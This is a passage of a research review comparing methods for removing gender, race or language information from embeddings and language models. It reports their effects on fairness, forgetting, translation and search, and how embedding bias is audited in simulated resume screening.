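Context-debias may have removed more than its 62% probe score suggests. The published lists contain 21 female and 30 male stereotyped words, so if every word counts equally, a probe that always answered "male" would score 59%.

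To measure fairness, the team trained each model on two tasks. One was to predict occupations in Bias in Bios, using the seven with the highest share of women and the seven with the highest share of men. The other was to detect toxic Jigsaw comments. They trained once on the original texts and once with gender-swapped copies added. The gaps in true-positive rates for BERT were:

| Method | Biographies, original texts | Biographies, swapped copies added | Comments, original texts | Comments, swapped copies added |
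|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.135 | 0.122 | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.055 | 0.026 |
| Context-debias | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Sent-debias | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.074 | 0.021 |

On the original texts, debiasing the model barely changed the gap for biographies and widened it for comments. Adding swapped copies to the task's own training data narrowed the gap in every row. Even that improvement is modest relative to the margins of error, which are 0.02 to 0.03 for biographies and 0.01 to 0.02 for comments.

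Sent-debias did much better on a third measure, the average change in a prediction after swapping the gendered words in a test biography. It cut this change from 0.051 to 0.007. Words like "she" now barely affected the classifier's predictions, but within the same occupation it still classified women and men correctly at different rates, presumably because their biographies differ in more than gendered words.

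Tokpo and colleagues conclude that these methods can hide bias instead of resolving it, and that none of them consistently makes decisions fairer when used alone. They recommend combining the methods with changes to the task's training data. The conclusion about hiding bias fits Sent-debias better than Context-debias, because Context-debias lowered the probe's accuracy. Fine-tuning may have restored the associations that Context-debias had removed, or those associations may never have caused the unfairness. Probing the models again after fine-tuning would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the team did not report doing so.

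### Why Obliviator's results look better

Akbari and colleagues report large gains in fairness from Obliviator, their kernel-based erasure method. The table gives results for predicting sentiment in the DIAL tweets, before debiasing and after Obliviator reduced the accuracy of race prediction to 55%. The true-positive figure is the root mean square of the gaps for happy and sad tweets.

| Sample | Demographic parity gap, before | After | True-positive gap, before | After |
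|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.108 | 0.024 | 0.136 | 0.091 |
| 60% skew | 0.227 | 0.060 | 0.241 | 0.105 |
| 70% skew | 0.311 | 0.065 | 0.321 | 0.092 |
| 80% skew | 0.375 | 0.067 | 0.382 | 0.092 |

In the most skewed sample, debiasing improved fairness partly by making the classifier less accurate. Its accuracy fell to 57.8%, and a classifier that guesses at random treats both groups alike.

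In the balanced sample, accuracy hardly fell, but a true-positive gap of 0.091 remained. If half of each group's tweets were happy, the two remaining gaps imply that the classifier recognised both happy and sad tweets better in one dialect, by about 6 percentage points for one sentiment and 11 for the other. Removing information about race cannot be expected to fix this, because the sentiment of one group's tweets may be harder to predict from the vectors.

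On Bias in Bios, Obliviator reduced the true-positive gap from 0.157 to 0.046 with BERT vectors. The demographic parity gap, averaged over 28 occupations, fell only from 0.0204 to 0.0147. Added up over all the occupations, the differences between the shares of women and men predicted to be in each one still come to 0.41. With equal numbers of women and men, one could guess a person's gender from the predicted occupation alone with about 60% accuracy, so the vectors still contained gender information.

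Three differences between the two studies could explain their results. Akbari and colleagues changed the finished embeddings and trained a classifier on those alone, while Tokpo and colleagues fine-tuned language models that took the text as input. Obliviator also learned from the attribute label of each text in the task, whereas the three older methods relied on general lists of gendered words. Finally, Obliviator targets nonlinear traces of the attribute, which Sent-debias leaves in place.

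Like Obliviator, Tokpo and Calders's encoder learns from labelled sentences, but its frozen classifier does not force the groups to overlap. Its effect on later decisions would probably depend on how much gender information it leaves in the embeddings and on whether the later system retrains the encoder. Neither study tested such an encoder.

### Content lost through training itself

Debiasing can make a model worse at later tasks even if removing the attribute does no harm, because any further training can overwrite what the model knew. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, separated the two effects by training BERT on three sets of news texts: some with gendered words, the same texts with those words swapped, and others with no gendered words. They usually trained on 10,000 texts for up to 400 passes.

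Stereotyping was measured with StereoSet, where a score of 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences. Forgetting was measured by perplexity, and the models were then tested on sentiment classification.

Training BERT on the swapped texts brought its StereoSet score to 50, as intended. Training it on texts with no gendered words did the same, which could only have worked by making BERT forget. The original and swapped texts caused about the same amount of forgetting and left BERT about equally good at sentiment, so swapping the words did no visible harm beyond that of the extra training. That harm was greatest for the texts with no gendered words.

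Adding more ordinary text, a common remedy for forgetting, increased it. Another common remedy, penalizing departures from the original model's predictions, left forgetting in BERT about the same at weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

The results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 were less clear. The three sets of texts produced similar results. The penalty reduced forgetting, but it also kept the model from losing its stereotypes, and perplexity still rose from 19 to 40.

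Liu and colleagues suspect that swapping also adds noise to neutral phrases. In "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash", training on the swapped version could link "pay with cash" to "she". They measured the similarity of such phrases to "she" and to "he" and kept the higher of the two. Training on swapped texts lowered this score, which shows that the embeddings of neutral phrases changed, but not that they got worse. The score is also a poor measure of bias. A phrase with a similarity of 0.5 to both words scores higher than one with 0.4 to "he" and 0 to "she", although only the second phrase favours a gender.

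Their design would be useful for testing Tokpo and Calders's encoder. One could replace the Bias Detector with a frozen classifier for an arbitrary property, such as whether a sentence mentions a colour, and train the encoder for just as long. Any content lost in both versions would have little to do with gender.

### When gender is content

A language model should not assume that a salesperson is a man, but it should know that a king is. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, try to remove the stereotype and keep the fact. Their method, 2DAMA, edits some of the layers inside a language model in three steps:

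1. Give the model sentences such as "The salesperson laughed because", using 219 professions that have no fixed gender, and find the directions inside the model that carry the stereotype.
2. Do the same with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen" to find the directions that carry factual gender.
3. Erase the stereotype with a version of LEACE, but spare any direction in which the stereotype is weak compared with factual gender. A threshold, t, sets how weak it must be.

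Erasing the stereotype provably leaves the covariance with factual gender unchanged if the two signals lie in directions at right angles and are independent given the model's internal vector. Real models do not meet these conditions. With t = 0.05, the method spared 12 to 22 directions in each edited layer of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. It erased about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

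To measure the effect on the model's output, they fitted the equation

P(he) − P(she) = aₛ × stereotype + a_f × fact + b

where human ratings from −1 (female) to 1 (male) describe how strongly each word suggests a gender by stereotype and by definition. Ideally, aₛ would fall to zero and a_f would stay the same.

| Model | aₛ, original | aₛ, plain erasure | aₛ, 2DAMA | a_f, original | a_f, plain erasure | a_f, 2DAMA |
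|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.244 | 0.098 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.159 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0.209 |

2DAMA kept more factual gender than plain erasure in all three models, but it also kept more of the stereotype. A higher ratio of a_f to a_s means that a method is more selective in keeping factual gender. With 2DAMA instead of plain erasure, this ratio rose from 1.62 to 1.73 for the 13-billion-parameter model, hardly changed for the 7-billion-parameter model, and fell from 1.87 to 1.49 for Llama 3. Much of the extra factual gender thus seems to come from erasing less overall.

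Translation gives a stronger reason to keep factual gender. German has separate words for a male doctor ("der Arzt") and a female one ("die Ärztin"), so a translator who ignores the gender in the English text will make mistakes. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited a translation model and scored how accurately it chose the gender of professions. The stereotype gap is how much better the model scored on sentences that fit the stereotype than on those that went against it, and the male–female gap is how much better it scored on men than on women, both in points out of 100.

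| Version | German, stereotype gap | German, male–female gap | Czech, stereotype gap | Czech, male–female gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| Plain erasure | 20.5 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

Plain erasure reduced the model's reliance on stereotypes but made it less even-handed between men and women, especially in Czech. 2DAMA with t = 0.05 avoided this in German but not in Czech. Raising t to 1 helped in Czech, but in German it turned a small advantage for men into a larger one for women. The German stereotype gap for t = 0.05 is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives a different figure, 14.4, for what appears to be the same setting. The quality of translations from English fell slightly. For German, the score on COMET, an automatic metric, dropped from 86.7 to about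 85.

Tokpo and Calders's bias loss can make this distinction only if the labels do, for example by counting "king" as neutral.

### When erasure improves the content

In some uses, the attribute is only a nuisance. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used LEACE to remove a document's source or language from its embedding, and search and clustering improved.

Suppose each embedding is a pair (content, language), and a search engine ranks documents by their dot product with the query. A German summary of a court case is (0.6, 0.8), a French summary of the same case is (0.6, −0.8), and a German summary of a different case is (−0.6, 0.8). If the first German summary is the query, its dot product is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 with the French summary and −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28 with the other German one, so the search returns the wrong case because the language matches.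 Without the language number, the products are 0.36 and −0.36, and the search returns the French summary instead.

Tokpo and Calders's content loss would count this improvement as damage, rising from 0 to 0.16.

The improvement can be just as large with real documents. On summaries of Swiss court decisions in German and Italian, the E5-large model ranked the matching summary first 17.5% of the time before erasure and 82.6% after it. MiniLM, a small model, improved only from 0.3% to 2.3%, because erasure can't teach a model a language it doesn't know. The team also clustered US congressional bills and newspaper articles by topic. Across ten models, erasure raised cluster purity, the share of documents that belong to their cluster's main topic, from 22–38% to 37–55%.

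Erasure did not seem to harm unrelated content. The team fitted it on one collection and applied it to standard search and sentence-similarity tests, and scores stayed about the same for both models tested. But the court summaries are a favourable case, because every decision exists in each language, so language is only weakly related to content. Erasure also needs enough examples of each label. It did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had supplied only a handful.

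### Evidence from hiring and search

There appears to be no published account of an employer or hiring vendor using debiased embeddings, and no audit of such a system. The available audits mostly test ordinary embeddings in simulated hiring.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* describes one such simulation, with over 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The embedding models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of cases and names associated with women in 11.1%. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a later summary by Wilson and Caliskan (2025) for the Brookings Institution, notes that few laws require audits of hiring systems. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) cites earlier research that found vendors' own evidence of fairness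 limited and hard to compare.

*Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best* (2025) simulates a system that selects résumés by embedding and then summarises them with a language model. Most of the bias came from the selection, so embeddings are a sensible place to intervene, at least in that simulation. But changes unrelated to race or gender sometimes altered the rankings about as much as changing the name did. Removing gender from the embedding would not fix this instability.

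Another simulation changes the text instead of the embedding. In *Foundation Models at Work* (2025), a language model rewrites job advertisements to reduce bias, and a matching system based on BERT embeddings then selects candidates.

Less is known about search engines and content moderation, where companies may use debiased embeddings without saying so. The GDELT Project's blog post *The Severe Gender & Racial Bias In Embedding Search* reports stark bias in a test of embedding search but does not try a remedy. Tokpo and colleagues' work on toxic comments is relevant to moderation, but it was an experiment, not a deployed system.

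The tools for a direct test in hiring already exist. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) presents a method that creates résumés differing only in signs of a protected characteristic, ranks them against a job description by cosine similarity, and calculates nine fairness measures with confidence intervals. The intervals matter because, according to *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), audits of embeddings often compare single averages without checking whether the difference could be noise. One could run the method on the same résumés with the original and the debiased embeddings. Adding pairs that differ only in a harmless detail, such as formatting, would measure how much the rankings shift even when the protected characteristic stays the same.
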